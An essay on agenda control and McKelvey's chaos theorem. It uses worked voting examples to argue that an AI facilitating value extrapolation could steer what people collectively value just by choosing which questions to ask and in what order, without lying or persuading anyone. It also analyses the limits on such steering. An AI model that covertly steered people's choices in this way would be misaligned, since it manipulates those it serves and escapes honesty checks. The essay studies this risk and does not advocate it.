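# Agenda control and McKelvey's chaos theorem: the power of an AI that chooses the order of value questions

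## Asking value questions one at a time

Agenda control is the power to decide which options a group votes on and in what order. Political scientists have mostly studied it in committees and parliaments, where a chair sets the order and the members vote. Their best-known result is a theorem that Richard McKelvey published in 1976. It shows that when options differ in several dimensions and the group chooses by successive majority votes, whoever picks the sequence of votes can steer the group to almost any outcome, even if all the members vote honestly and the chair never argues for any option.

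An AI could come to hold the same power. Some researchers have proposed value extrapolation, in which a very capable system works out what people would value if they knew more and reflected longer, and then acts on what it finds. Nobody can reflect on everything at once, so someone or something has to put the questions to real people, or to a model of them, a few at a time. This facilitator sets an agenda just as a committee chair does.

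### The wish an AI would have to work out

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gave the idea its best-known form. It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has two boxes to choose from. Fred guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but in a sense he wants box B, since he would pick it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

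Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same step to humankind. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had matured together. The boxes are an example of knowing more. Thinking faster would help the man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, and who would see a much simpler way if he had another week to think. If Fred intends to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the extrapolation based on the person he would like to be leaves the killing out. To account for people maturing together, the AI has to model them talking to and influencing each other, because Yudkowsky does not want to know what a person would decide alone in a padded cell.

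"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement for general readers, gives the example that nearly everyone, on reflection, might want not to be turned into paperclips, while people never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then stop anyone from being turned into paperclips but not intervene on pizza toppings.

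Yudkowsky did not claim to know how to compute any of this. He called the procedure a "dynamic" and described its inner workings as "something complicated". He was clearer about what it should approximate, which is what a person would believe after gaining new knowledge, thinking for a year, and then growing up for another fifty years. The AI would predict this from a detailed model of the person's mind.

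Yudkowsky imagines asking Fred, now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, what the code of a good AI should look like. Fred would have to answer "moral questions he doesn't know how to ask". He cannot list those questions himself, so they have to come from a teacher, a program or chance, and fifty years of imagined education would need a syllabus. Yudkowsky grants that Freds with different histories would probably write different AIs. He also acknowledges that "[t]he decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and he chooses part of the order himself by having the system ask whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it asks what kind of AI Fred's volition wants. There is a good reason for that order, but it is still a designer's choice.

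Critics are still responding to the proposal more than twenty years later. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) agree that AI should aim at something better than people's everyday preferences, but they would start from a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness rather than wait for someone to solve the whole problem of extrapolation.

The 2004 essay is ambiguous about voting. Yudkowsky denies that coherence is a majority vote, since a strong and settled preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one in 60%. Yet he turns to majority votes when he describes how disputes would be settled. For example, a majority vote of extrapolated volitions would decide whether wiser people's volitions should weigh more. Any process that combines many people's answers into one needs a rule for doing so, and majority rule is simple enough to work through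 by hand.

### Two options at a time

An option is anything the group could end up with, such as a law, a principle or a ranking of principles. A pairwise question asks each person which of two options they prefer. Under majority rule, the option that more than half of them choose wins. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) say in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* that the winner "beats" the loser, and the complete record of which option beats which is the majority relation. The status quo, or default, is the option that stands unless a vote replaces it.

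Authors use "agenda" in slightly different senses. Bredereck and colleagues use it for the order of the options, while *Dealing with incomplete agents' preferences and an uncertain agenda* (2009) uses it for the order of the comparisons. A facilitator often chooses the options or questions as well as their order, so a definition that includes both suits a facilitator better.

Many legislatures, including the British and Swedish parliaments and the US Congress, vote on options in pairs, using what Bredereck and colleagues call the amendment procedure. Members vote between the first two options on the agenda, drop the loser, and then vote between the winner and the next option, until the list runs out. A person answers sincerely when they choose between the two options in front of them on their merits, without considering later questions.

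Suppose three people have to tell an AI which of three principles comes first when they conflict. The principles are freedom (people run their own lives, even badly), equality (everyone gets the same share) and posterity (resources go to those not yet born). Ana ranks them freedom, equality, posterity. Ben ranks them equality, freedom, posterity. Carla ranks them posterity, freedom, equality. Freedom beats equality with the votes of Ana and Carla, and it beats posterity with the votes of Ana and Ben. An option that beats every other option one-on-one is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Under the amendment procedure, a Condorcet winner wins every vote it enters, so it is chosen whatever the order of the votes.

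Now let Ben change his mind about one thing. He still puts equality first, but he ranks posterity above freedom.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | freedom | equality | posterity |
| Ben | equality | posterity | freedom |
| Carla | posterity | freedom | equality |

Freedom still beats equality, with votes from Ana and Carla, and equality still beats posterity, with votes from Ana and Ben. But posterity now beats freedom, because Ben has joined Carla. The majority preferences now form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, although each person's own ranking is consistent. There is no longer a Condorcet winner, and with two votes to hold, the winner depends on which pair is voted on first.

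| Opening question | Survivor | Second question | Final result | The question nobody puts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| freedom or equality | freedom | freedom or posterity | posterity | equality or posterity (equality would win) |
| equality or posterity | equality | equality or freedom | freedom | posterity or freedom (posterity would win) |
| posterity or freedom | posterity | posterity or equality | equality | freedom or equality (freedom would win) |

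Each option wins under one of the three openings. The facilitator can make a favourite win by holding it back until the last vote. A facilitator who wants freedom to win opens with equality against posterity, which eliminates posterity, the only option that could have beaten freedom. Ana, Ben and Carla always answer sincerely, and each would give the same answer to a question in any row of the table. In every row, two of the three prefer the option eliminated first to the final result, but no vote is held between those two options.

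Asking for a full ranking does not prevent agenda control. *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* (2020) analyses a committee that ranks all the options by voting on pairs, in an order that the chair picks. Once the committee has put one option above a second and the second above a third, the first counts as above the third without a vote. With Ana, Ben and Carla, two questions can therefore settle the whole ranking, and the result depends on which pair is skipped. Skipping freedom against posterity gives freedom, equality, posterity, which is Ana's ranking. Skipping freedom against equality gives Ben's, and skipping equality against posterity gives Carla's. So the chair in effect picks whose ranking becomes the group's.

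The same analysis applies when the chair is an adviser to a single leader, because it requires only a fixed answer to each pairwise question. One person's preferences can also form a cycle. Arbital's example is a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions.

Bredereck and colleagues found that successful agenda control was very rare in real-world voting data. They also proved that, under both of the parliamentary procedures they studied, a computer can quickly find an order that makes a given option win, if one exists. A chair therefore usually fails because no such order exists. This is a serious reason not to read too much into an example with three people. However, the finding does not carry over directly to McKelvey's setting, where the options fill a space of several dimensions and a Condorcet winner hardly ever exists.

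### What a facilitator may choose

The order of the votes is only one of the things a facilitator may control, and the others can work where order does not. Parliaments often split them up. According to Bredereck and colleagues, the order of options may depend on the speaker, on the government, on the date of submission, or on a convention such as putting the most extreme proposal first and the status quo last. An AI that runs a reflection process might hold all of these powers at once:

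- Which options appear. With the cycle in place, a facilitator who leaves out posterity gets freedom after a single vote. More worryingly, this power survives the presence of a Condorcet winner. Before Ben's change freedom won under every order of pairwise votes, but a facilitator who never mentions freedom gets equality. Ana might notice. Fred the hunter-gatherer would not miss a question he had never heard of.
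- How the questions pair the options. Germany, France and Spain, among others, use the successive procedure, which asks of each option in turn whether a majority prefers it to everything still behind it on the list. Go back to Ben's original ranking and put freedom at the head of the list. Only Ana prefers it to both of the others, so it falls, and equality then beats posterity. Freedom has lost although it would beat each rival in a straight vote.
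- The order of the questions, as in the table. Yudkowsky would let his system try two orders of evaluation, though not every possible order, in search of one that yields agreement.
- The starting point. If freedom is the status quo and there is time for one question, the facilitator can keep freedom, by putting equality against it, or bring in posterity. Equality is out of reach. In Yudkowsky's scheme the programmers choose the first definition of volition, and he accepts that different reasonable first definitions may settle into different final ones.
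- When to stop. Start from freedom again, and put posterity against it, then equality, then freedom. Every challenger wins and the group is back where it began. The result is whatever stands when the questions end.

Starting over is closely related to stopping. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers should have perhaps three tries at a definition of volition if the earlier ones fail, which he calculates would give them 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the binary logarithm of three). He uses "gerrymandering" to mean going through many definitions to find one that suits the programmer. By the same measure, the facilitator in the table also has 1.6 bits of influence, because the facilitator can choose any one of three results. That is the most influence anyone could have when only three results are possible.

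A facilitator may write down every question beforehand or choose each one after hearing the last answer. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) calls the second arrangement real-time agenda control and contrasts it with a fixed agenda. In its opening example, an agenda setter and an odd number of voters choose among four policies, and the winner of each round becomes the default for the next. The setter cannot commit to a plan in advance, which might have weakened her, but she can still get her favourite policy in three rounds. An AI in conversation with people would normally choose its questions in real time.

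The AI would probably also know more than a human chair about how people will answer. The chair in *Agenda-manipulation in ranking* does not know how the members will vote, and much of the paper analyzes what she can achieve anyway. An AI that extrapolates people's values has to predict their answers to do its job.

### Neither lying nor persuading

The political scientist William Riker (1991) distinguished rhetoric, which is persuasion, from heresthetic, the art of arranging the choice itself, in which conviction is "at best secondary or not involved at all". The three-person example fits the second description. A facilitator who told Ben something false about posterity, or gave him reasons to move it up or down, would succeed by changing his ranking. In the table, all three rankings are the same after the last question as before the first, whichever option wins.

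Rules against dishonesty may therefore miss this kind of agenda control. Kazeev and Phan want honesty to be a hard constraint on AI, and they count an answer as dishonest if it is strategically incomplete for the sake of approval. Yet when candour and good outcomes conflict, they allow the AI the same latitude as an honest clinician in "framing, emphasis, staging of information". Choosing the order of questions looks a lot like staging. Omitting a question is a harder case under their rule, and might depend on the facilitator's reasons.

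With real people, the order of the questions may also change minds. Someone who hears about posterity first may keep thinking about grandchildren for the rest of the conversation. Any such influence would add to the effect shown in the table, which requires only fixed preferences and sincere answers.

A facilitator can determine what three people turn out to value as a group just by choosing what to ask them, if their majority preferences form a cycle. It can do this without lying, arguing, changing anyone's preferences or misrecording an answer. An AI working for all of humanity would face far more people and a practically unlimited supply of options, and some of those people might see where the questions were leading.

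## What the chaos theorems prove

The three principles in the last example were separate items, so the facilitator could choose among at most three results. But most questions of value come in degrees. An AI could set aside a little for future generations, a lot, or any amount in between. Political scientists treat such options as points in a space, which is a line if the options differ in one respect and a plane if they differ in two. Each voter has an ideal point, the position they like best. The simplest version of the model assumes Euclidean preferences, which means that a voter always prefers whichever of two options is closer to their ideal point.

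Miller's *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (2014) traces the model to the economist Duncan Black, who began publishing on it in 1948. Majority rule is orderly when the options lie on a line, but it has a reputation for chaos when they lie on a plane. Miller thinks that reputation is partly deserved.

### On a line, the middle wins

Suppose the only question is what share of its resources an AI should set aside for posterity. Carla wants 5%, Ben wants 10% and Ana wants 30%. Ben is the median voter, since one person wants a higher share than he does and one wants a lower share. If the facilitator puts 10% against any higher figure, Ben and Carla vote for 10%. If the other figure is lower, Ben and Ana vote for 10%. So 10%, the median voter's ideal point, is a Condorcet winner.

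This is Black's median voter theorem, and it holds for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if, of two options on the same side of her ideal point, she prefers the nearer one. They need not be Euclidean, so Ana may hate falling short of 30% much more than she hates overshooting it. Under these conditions majority votes never form a cycle. If freedom, equality and posterity were three points on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences would rank the middle one last. In the cycle each of the three was somebody's last choice, so they could not have been three points on a line.

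If preferences are Euclidean as well, a majority prefers one figure to another exactly when Ben does, so each new winner lies closer to 10% than the one before. The facilitator still has some power. If the current figure is 30%, a facilitator who never mentions 10% could move the group to 1%, or to 18%, and stop there. But no sequence of questions could move the group to 31%.

### Median lines

A second question is how far the AI may overrule people's choices for their own good. Each option is now a pair of numbers, the change in overruling and the change in what the AI sets aside for posterity, both in arbitrary units, so present practice is (0, 0). Ana wants more for posterity and no change in overruling, so her ideal point is (0, 2). Ben wants less of both, and his is (−√3, −1), or about (−1.73, −1). Carla wants more overruling and less for posterity, and hers is (√3, −1). The three points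 form an equilateral triangle centered on (0, 0), each 2 units from it.

If the facilitator offered only options along one straight line through this plane, there would be no cycle. Each person's favourite spot on the line would be the one nearest their ideal point, and the median of those spots would beat every other spot on the line. Cycles can arise when successive questions run in different directions, because the median voter in one direction is often not the median voter in another.

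A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side of it. The line through Ben and Carla is a median line, because Ana is above it and nobody is below it. The lines along the other two sides of the triangle are also median lines, as is any line that runs through one person and between the other two.

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, use median lines to find out which options beat a given status quo. If the status quo lies off a median line, every point on the straight path between it and its mirror image across that line beats the status quo.

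With an odd number of voters, fewer than half are on the status quo's side of the median line, so a majority are on the line or beyond it. The points equally far from the status quo and the new proposal form a line halfway between the two. As long as the proposal is short of the reflection, this halfway line is on the status quo's side of the median line, so the whole majority is closer to the proposal.

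Reflecting the status quo (0, 0) across the line through Ben and Carla gives (0, −2). Ben and Carla both prefer any point between (0, 0) and (0, −2), such as (0, −1.9), to the status quo. The same construction works for the other two pairs of people, so the options that beat (0, 0) fill three petal-shaped regions, each pointing away from the one person who would vote against the options in it.

### A balance that almost never holds

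Any option off a median line loses to some other option, so an unbeaten option must lie on every median line. The three sides of a triangle have no point in common, so Ana, Ben and Carla have no Condorcet winner.

Charles Plott described the exception in 1967. As Miller restates it, an option is unbeaten if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters can be paired so that the two ideal points in each pair are on opposite sides of the option, on a straight line through it. For example, suppose one of five voters is at the centre and the others are one unit to the north, south, east and west. Any move away from the centre attracts at most two of the outer four, and the other three voters oppose it. Davis, DeGroot and Hinich showed in 1972 that under this symmetry a majority always prefers whichever of two options is closer to the centre, so majority preferences cannot cycle in the plane,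 just as they cannot on a line.

If the eastern voter now moves a tenth of a unit north, to (1, 0.1), the option (−0.004, 0.08), just north of the centre, is closer than the centre to the northern, eastern and western voters, and it wins by three votes to two. This is typical. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, points out that Plott's arrangement need not survive even a slight change in preferences, and nothing keeps real people in exactly opposed pairs. There is a small exception when several voters share the central ideal point. According to Miller, that point is then unbeaten if fewer than half of the ideal points lie on either side of every line through it.

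Saari also worked out when an unbeaten option can survive small changes in voters' preferences. If a proposal needs q of n votes to pass and voters have Euclidean preferences, a voter's ideal point can stay unbeaten after small shifts only if the space has at most 2q − n dimensions. Under simple majority rule, that limit is one dimension for an odd number of voters and two for an even number.

So the case against majority rule on a plane is weaker for even-numbered groups. If four voters are at the corners of a four-sided figure, the point where the diagonals cross is unbeaten, because any other point wins at most two votes and a tie does not replace the status quo. If the voters shift a little, the crossing point moves with them but remains unbeaten. In three dimensions, even-numbered groups lose this stability too.

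### Four votes, each won two to one

None of this shows how far the cycles reach. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that they would usually stay within small areas of the policy space and so would hardly matter. According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, Tullock supported his argument with illustrations, and his article prompted McKelvey to study the question systematically.

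*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) assumes that voters have Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions. It proves that if every option can be beaten, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other. This holds even for Pareto-dominated options, meaning those for which some other option is better for at least one person and worse for nobody.

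For example, a facilitator working with Ana, Ben and Carla starts from present practice and makes four proposals, and the winner of each vote becomes the new status quo.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Carla's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | (0, −2) | Ben, Carla | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (2√3, 0) | Ana, Carla | 4 | 5.3 | 2 |
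| 3 | (−2√3, 4) | Ana, Ben | 4 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 4 | (−2√3, −6) | Ben, Carla | 8.7 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

The distances are from each person's ideal point to the proposal in that row. Each proposal is the reflection of the previous one across the side of the triangle between the two people who vote for it. The facilitator stops slightly short of the exact reflection, because there those two people would be just as far away as before and would have no reason to vote for it. Stopping 0.01 short each time brings the group to about (−3.45, −5.97), and the final distances still round to 8.7, 5.3 and 7.2.

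Every vote passes two to one. Each person has a fixed ideal point and judges every proposal by its distance from it. Each vote brings its two supporters slightly closer to their ideal points but moves the third person much farther away, and the three take turns losing. The final outcome sets aside six units less for posterity than present practice, although Ben and Carla wanted only one unit less and Ana wanted two more. All three would rather have stayed at (0, 0).

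The first two votes are enough to create a cycle. The winner of the second vote is near (2√3, 0), and if the facilitator then put it against (0, 0), Ana and Ben would vote to return to (0, 0). The three options therefore beat each other in a circle, as freedom, equality and posterity did, even though each voter here just prefers the nearer option.

A facilitator can gain from this even if it doesn't want an extreme result. Suppose it agrees with Ana. If it offers her ideal point (0, 2) against present practice, Ben and Carla vote it down. But if it first proposes a point just short of (√3, 1), Ana and Carla accept. It then proposes (0, 2), and Ana and Ben accept, Ben because the point that Ana and Carla just chose is even further from his ideal. The group ends up at Ana's ideal point, and by symmetry two questions could have led it to Ben's or Carla's instead.

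The facilitator could also lead the group far in the opposite direction. If it keeps the first three proposals in the table but replaces the fourth with (0, 5), Ana and Carla vote in favour. The group then sets aside five more units than at present, an outcome that would have lost unanimously in a direct vote against (0, 0).

### Why there is always a way further out

The same method works for any group without an unbeaten option. The proof for a plane and an odd number of voters first shows that the facilitator can always lead the group further out, and then that from far enough out the facilitator can bring it to any point.

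The yolk is the smallest circle that intersects every median line, and the number of votes a facilitator needs depends on its size. If no point lies on all the median lines, the yolk has a radius r greater than zero, and at least three median lines are tangent to it and form a triangle around it. For Ana, Ben and Carla, these lines are the sides of their own triangle, the yolk's centre is (0, 0) and r is 1.

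For any status quo, at least one of the three grazing lines has the status quo and the centre on the same side. Let h be the status quo's distance from that line. If we turn the picture so that the line is horizontal and the centre is r above it, the status quo is h − r above the level of the centre (or below it, if h is smaller than r), and its reflection is h + r below that level. The reflection has the same horizontal position, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from the centre grows by (h + r)² − (h − r)² = 4rh.

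Feld and colleagues leave this calculation to the reader and conclude that for every option there is another that both beats it and is further from the centre. The facilitator can also keep the steps from shrinking so fast that the group never gets past some limit. No point can be closer to all three sides of a triangle than the centre of its inscribed circle is, so the facilitator can always choose a line for which h is at least r. Each reflection then adds at least 4r² to the squared distance, and stopping slightly short reduces this gain by as little as the facilitator likes. In the table, the squared distances from (0, 0) are 4, 12, 28 and 48.

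In the second part, the facilitator can choose any target. Once the group is so far out that everyone is further from the current outcome than from the target, the facilitator proposes the target and everybody votes for it. A series of votes can therefore lead from any option to any other. In spaces with more dimensions, median planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents replace median lines. Feld and colleagues note that in three dimensions there are always four such planes tangent to the ball, and similar results follow.

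The proof also shows that a small change in the voters' positions can abruptly change where votes can lead. If the five voters in the compass arrangement are perfectly symmetric, r is zero and no chain of votes can lead away from the centre. Once the eastern voter moves a tenth of a unit, r is positive and chains can lead anywhere. Miller calls this a "puzzling discontinuity". Part of the explanation is that a small r allows only small gains from each vote.

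### The generalisation of 1979

Real preferences rarely depend only on an option's distance from a person's ideal. Someone may care ten times as much about one issue as about another, or want more of one thing only if there is also more of the other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) drops the Euclidean assumption. It requires only that voters' preferences be continuous, so that a tiny change in an option never causes a jump in how much they like it, and that no two voters' preferences coincide in any neighbourhood. Under those conditions, a majority path still leads from almost any option to almost any other, except under what McKelvey calls extremely restrictive conditions on the boundary of the cycle.

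The theorem covers more than simple majority rule. It holds for every rule under which exactly one side can decide, however the group splits in two. Weighted voting qualifies if the weights rule out ties. Giving some people's answers more weight would therefore not remove the problem, unless one person's weight exceeded everyone else's combined.

McKelvey also concluded that his result undermines a natural way to repair the majority relation, which is to treat the options in a cycle as tied and rank one option above another only if it beats the other through a chain of majority wins and no chain leads back. This works when the cycle contains only a few options. But if virtually every option is in the same cycle, virtually all options tie, and the ranking contains almost no information.

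### Schofield's theorem and its correction

Schofield's theorem, from *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978), differs from McKelvey's, although reference works often speak of a single McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem. Miller complains that people mistakenly conflate the two. Schofield's theorem is about continuous paths, along which the group moves in arbitrarily small steps, each supported by a majority.

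In the triangle example, a facilitator that moves the group in tiny steps can lead it from (0, 0) down to (0, −1), halfway between Ben and Carla, with their support. Another step down would take both of them further from what they want, so they would stop supporting it. The facilitator can then move the group with the support of Ana and Carla, or Ana and Ben, but the same thing happens at the other two sides. To reach (0, −2), it has to jump over the line between Ben and Carla in a single vote. On a plane, according to Miller, continuous paths remain essentially inside the Pareto set, the options that are not Pareto-dominated, which here is the triangle itself. A facilitator that could only suggest small adjustments to people's current position would therefore have much less power over these three people than McKelvey's theorem suggests.

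More dimensions weaken this protection. McKelvey and Schofield argued in *Structural Instability of the Core* that a space with enough dimensions almost never has an unbeaten option. With one more dimension, the cycles come arbitrarily close to every point, and with two more, the cycling options also form a connected set. How many dimensions are enough depends on the number of voters and the size of the majority required.

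Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that Schofield and McKelvey's proofs behind those numbers were incorrect and derived the dimensions that their method implies. Saari then found the exact values, including the limit of 2q − n given above. The error concerned how many dimensions it takes before an unbeaten option typically disappears. It does not affect the reflection argument, which uses only median lines and distances, and anyone can check the votes in the table with a calculator.

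### What a path does not guarantee

Many readers took the theorems to mean that anything can happen under majority rule. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics (1982)* opens by complaining that they had caused "much mischief", and repeats a quip about them, that when majority rule breaks down, it breaks down completely.

McKelvey proved only that a path of majority votes exists between any two options, for people whose preferences never change. He did not show how long the path is, and it may have so many steps that nobody would ever follow it to the end. He also did not show that groups drift along such paths by themselves. From most positions, some majority would also vote to move back towards the centre, so it takes someone with a destination in mind to lead a group steadily outward.

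Even then the facilitator needs favourable conditions. Feld and colleagues list several, and add that McKelvey recognised most of them himself:

- The facilitator knows everyone's preferences. Otherwise it cannot tell which proposal will pass next.
- People vote sincerely, or have no choice but to do so because they learn of each proposal only when it comes up. People who can see the whole agenda may look ahead and vote differently.
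- The status quo comes first. Under the usual parliamentary practice of voting on it last, the final outcome in the table would face (0, 0) directly and lose by three votes to none.
- There is no limit on the number of proposals or on how much each one may differ from the last.
- People notice and act on very small improvements.

The last condition looks like the least plausible, since few people would support a drastic change in policy to get 0.01 closer to their ideal. Feld and colleagues expect a facilitator to be considerably weaker if voters refuse such small gains. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla, in the triangle, reject any proposal that does not bring them at least 0.1 closer, a twentieth of their original distance. The facilitator then cannot move the policy as far with each vote, but four votes still lead to about (−3.15, −5.46), at distances of 8.1, 4.7 and 6.6 from the three ideal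 points. If the voters demanded much larger improvements, the facilitator would eventually be unable to continue.

The result also depends on the facilitator alone deciding which question comes next, and whether there is one. If any of the three could call another vote on present practice after the fourth vote, all of them would support it, and the group would leave an outcome that none of them wants. Feld and colleagues therefore think that the chaos theorems matter most where a single agent controls the agenda, and much less where several people compete to make proposals.

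## How many questions it takes, and how far they can lead

McKelvey's theorem does not specify how long a chain of majority votes has to be. A facilitator could plausibly get a group through four votes, but hardly four thousand. Feld and colleagues worked out how far a facilitator can lead a group in a given number of votes, which depends on where the group starts and on the size of its yolk.

### The most that one vote can do

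The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre is the middle of the group in roughly the way that the median voter is the middle of a line. The yolk's radius r, which is 1 for Ana, Ben and Carla, measures how far the group is from having a Condorcet winner.

Suppose the status quo is at distance d from the yolk's centre. If the number of voters is odd, there is one median line at right angles to any direction the facilitator chooses, and a proposal in that direction passes only if it stops short of the status quo's mirror image across that line. So how far from the centre one vote can lead depends on how far from the centre a mirror image can be.

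Reflecting the status quo across a line through the centre would leave it at the same distance d from the centre. The median line is parallel to such a line and at most r away from it, because it has to touch the yolk. Moving a line by r moves the reflection by 2r, so the mirror image is at most d + 2r from the centre, and so is every point on the straight path to it.

One vote can therefore take the group no further than d + 2r from the centre, and k votes no further than d + 2kr. Ana, Ben and Carla started at the centre, so the limits for their four votes were 2, 4, 6 and 8. The actual distances were about 2, 3.5, 5.3 and 6.9. The limit is loose because it uses only the centre and radius of the yolk and ignores where the individual voters are. Feld and colleagues give an example with the same triangle in which the formula allows a facilitator to get almost 4r from the centre in two votes,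 but doing so takes at least three.

The formula also explains why a tiny change seemed to matter so much in the compass arrangement of five voters. After the eastern voter moves a tenth of a unit north, the yolk is the circle inside the thin triangle formed by the western, central and eastern voters. Its radius r is only about 0.025, so each vote gains at most 0.05, and a facilitator would need at least twenty votes to bring the group as far out as the four outer voters. If the eastern voter had moved only a hundredth of a unit, the facilitator would need about two hundred. In the triangle of Ana, Ben and Carla, one vote was enough to go almost as far out as the voters themselves. Feld and colleagues conclude that agenda control grows continuously with the size of the yolk, even though McKelvey's theorem separates groups only by whether they have an unbeaten option.

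### Back to the middle in two votes

Leading a group inward is much easier than leading it outward. A proposal more than 2r closer to the centre than the status quo always passes. After their fourth vote, Ana, Ben and Carla are 6.9 units out, so any proposal within 4.9 units of the centre would win the next vote, and that single vote can undo all four.

A proposal that is only slightly more central than the status quo may fail in a direct vote, but the facilitator can always get it passed in two votes. Suppose the status quo is Ana's ideal point, (0, 2), and the facilitator wants (1.5, 0.8), which is 1.7 units from the centre, while the status quo is 2 units away. Ana and Ben would reject it in a direct vote, so the facilitator first proposes (−1, −1), which Ben and Carla prefer to (0, 2). Then it proposes (1.5, 0.8), which Ana and Carla prefer to (−1, −1).

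Feld and colleagues prove that a stepping stone like this always exists. Their proof uses covering, where one option covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. They show that an option can only cover options further from the centre than itself, so the status quo cannot cover a more central target. Therefore, either the target beats the status quo directly, or some third option beats the status quo and loses to the target.

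The two-vote result holds for a yolk of any size, so the facilitator can lead even a group that very nearly has a Condorcet winner to any option more central than the present one. The farther out the group starts, the more options this includes. From 6.9 units out, the facilitator could bring the group in one vote to the ideal point of Ana, Ben or Carla, whichever it preferred. Ending up at a more central option is therefore a weak guarantee of fairness.

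### When proposals have to stay close together

The four votes in the triangle moved the group by 2, 4, 8 and 10 units. The third vote took it from much more overruling of people's choices than at present to much less. Feld and colleagues point out that a path must swing back and forth like this, further each time, to get close to the limit of d + 2kr.

Many groups would not accept that. They may have a rule, or just a habit, that a new proposal cannot differ too much from the current one. Such a limit severely slows movement away from the centre but hardly affects movement towards it, apart from making each step shorter.

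In the previous section, each reflection added 4rh to the squared distance from the centre, where h was the distance from the status quo to the median line. A reflection moves the group by 2h, so the squared distance grows by at most 2r for each unit the group moves. In the triangle, r is 1 and the four steps add up to 24 units, so the squared distance should be 48, which it is.

If r is 1 and no step may be longer than 6, each vote can add at most 12 to the squared distance. Feld and colleagues calculated what this does to a facilitator at various distances from the centre:

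| Distance from the centre now | Furthest after one vote, steps of any length | Furthest after one vote, steps of at most 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 12 | 10.58 |
| 30 | 32 | 30.20 |

The rule makes no difference at 2 units from the centre, but at 30 units it removes nine-tenths of what the facilitator could otherwise gain. The effect is even larger over many votes. A facilitator needs at least 5 votes to get from 10 units out to 20 without the rule, and at least 25 with it. Getting from 30 to 60 takes at least 15 votes without the rule and at least 225 with it.

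Feld and colleagues suspect that a step limit would eventually stop outward movement on a plane but not in higher dimensions, though they did not try to prove this. Their conjecture would fit Schofield's finding that tiny steps keep a group more or less within the Pareto set on a plane but not in higher dimensions.

The rule also requires a measure of how far apart two proposals are. This is easy with one issue. With two, someone has to decide how much extra overruling is as big a change as one extra unit for posterity, and a facilitator who sets that ratio can make some large changes look small.

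### When the status quo comes last

If the group votes on the status quo last, as British and American parliamentary procedure normally requires, the final outcome must either be the status quo or beat it. The outcome therefore cannot be more than d + 2r from the centre, however many proposals the facilitator makes.

Long chains of questions are useless under this rule. According to Feld and colleagues, the facilitator can do no better than to offer its favourite among the options that beat the status quo as a take-it-or-leave-it choice.

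Without the rule, the facilitator who agrees with Ana could bring the group from (0, 0) to her ideal point in two votes. With the rule, Ben and Carla would vote at the end to return to (0, 0). The best the facilitator can now do for Ana is a point just short of (0.73, 0.73). Carla accepts it because it is slightly closer to her ideal point than (0, 0) is, and Ana ends up about 1.5 units from hers instead of 2. The facilitator can choose to make the deal with Ben instead of Carla, but it still gets much less than it would without the rule.

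The rule helps less when the status quo is so bad that almost anything beats it. If the status quo were the point reached after the four votes, 6.9 units out, the facilitator could offer any of the three ideal points and win, even with the status quo voted on last.

Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, makes a related point about closed rules in the US House of Representatives, under which members must accept or reject a committee's bill as it stands. He accepts that this agenda control lets the committee move the outcome towards its own preferences. But the committee can do so only as long as a majority prefers its bill to no bill.

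### Voters who ignore small gains

These limits apply even to a facilitator who knows everyone's preferences and faces people who will vote for any improvement, however small. Feld and colleagues kept those two assumptions to find out what majority rule itself prevents.

In the triangle, the facilitator could never move the group away from (0, 0) if Ana, Ben and Carla all ignored gains of 0.27 or less. The best proposal for Ben and Carla together is the point halfway between them, which is 1.73 units from each. The point (0, 0) is 2 units from each, so a proposal can bring two people at most 0.27 closer to what they want. When the three ignored only gains below 0.1, four votes could still lead them a long way out.

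For any group on a plane, no proposal can beat the centre of the yolk if members vote for a change only when it brings them closer to their ideal points by more than r, the yolk's radius. In any one direction, the members whose ideal points lie more than r beyond the centre are never a majority, and nobody can gain more from a move in that direction than the distance their ideal point lies beyond the centre. So a group with a small yolk needs only a little inertia to protect the centre.

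Grofman thinks that real groups have this inertia, and he describes two norms that he studied with Scott Feld. Under the "benefit of the doubt" norm, people change the status quo only if the alternative is clearly better, partly because they know the status quo but are unsure about the alternative. Under the "no-quibbling" norm, they ignore proposals that differ only trivially from one another. According to Grofman, centrally located options can become safe if many voters give the status quo a very small benefit of the doubt, or if a few randomly scattered voters give it a large one.

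### How large the yolk is

The limits are strict only if the yolk is small compared with the spread of the voters' ideal points. With three voters, the yolk can be large. In 1989, Feld and colleagues expected it to be small in most groups and to shrink as more people joined.

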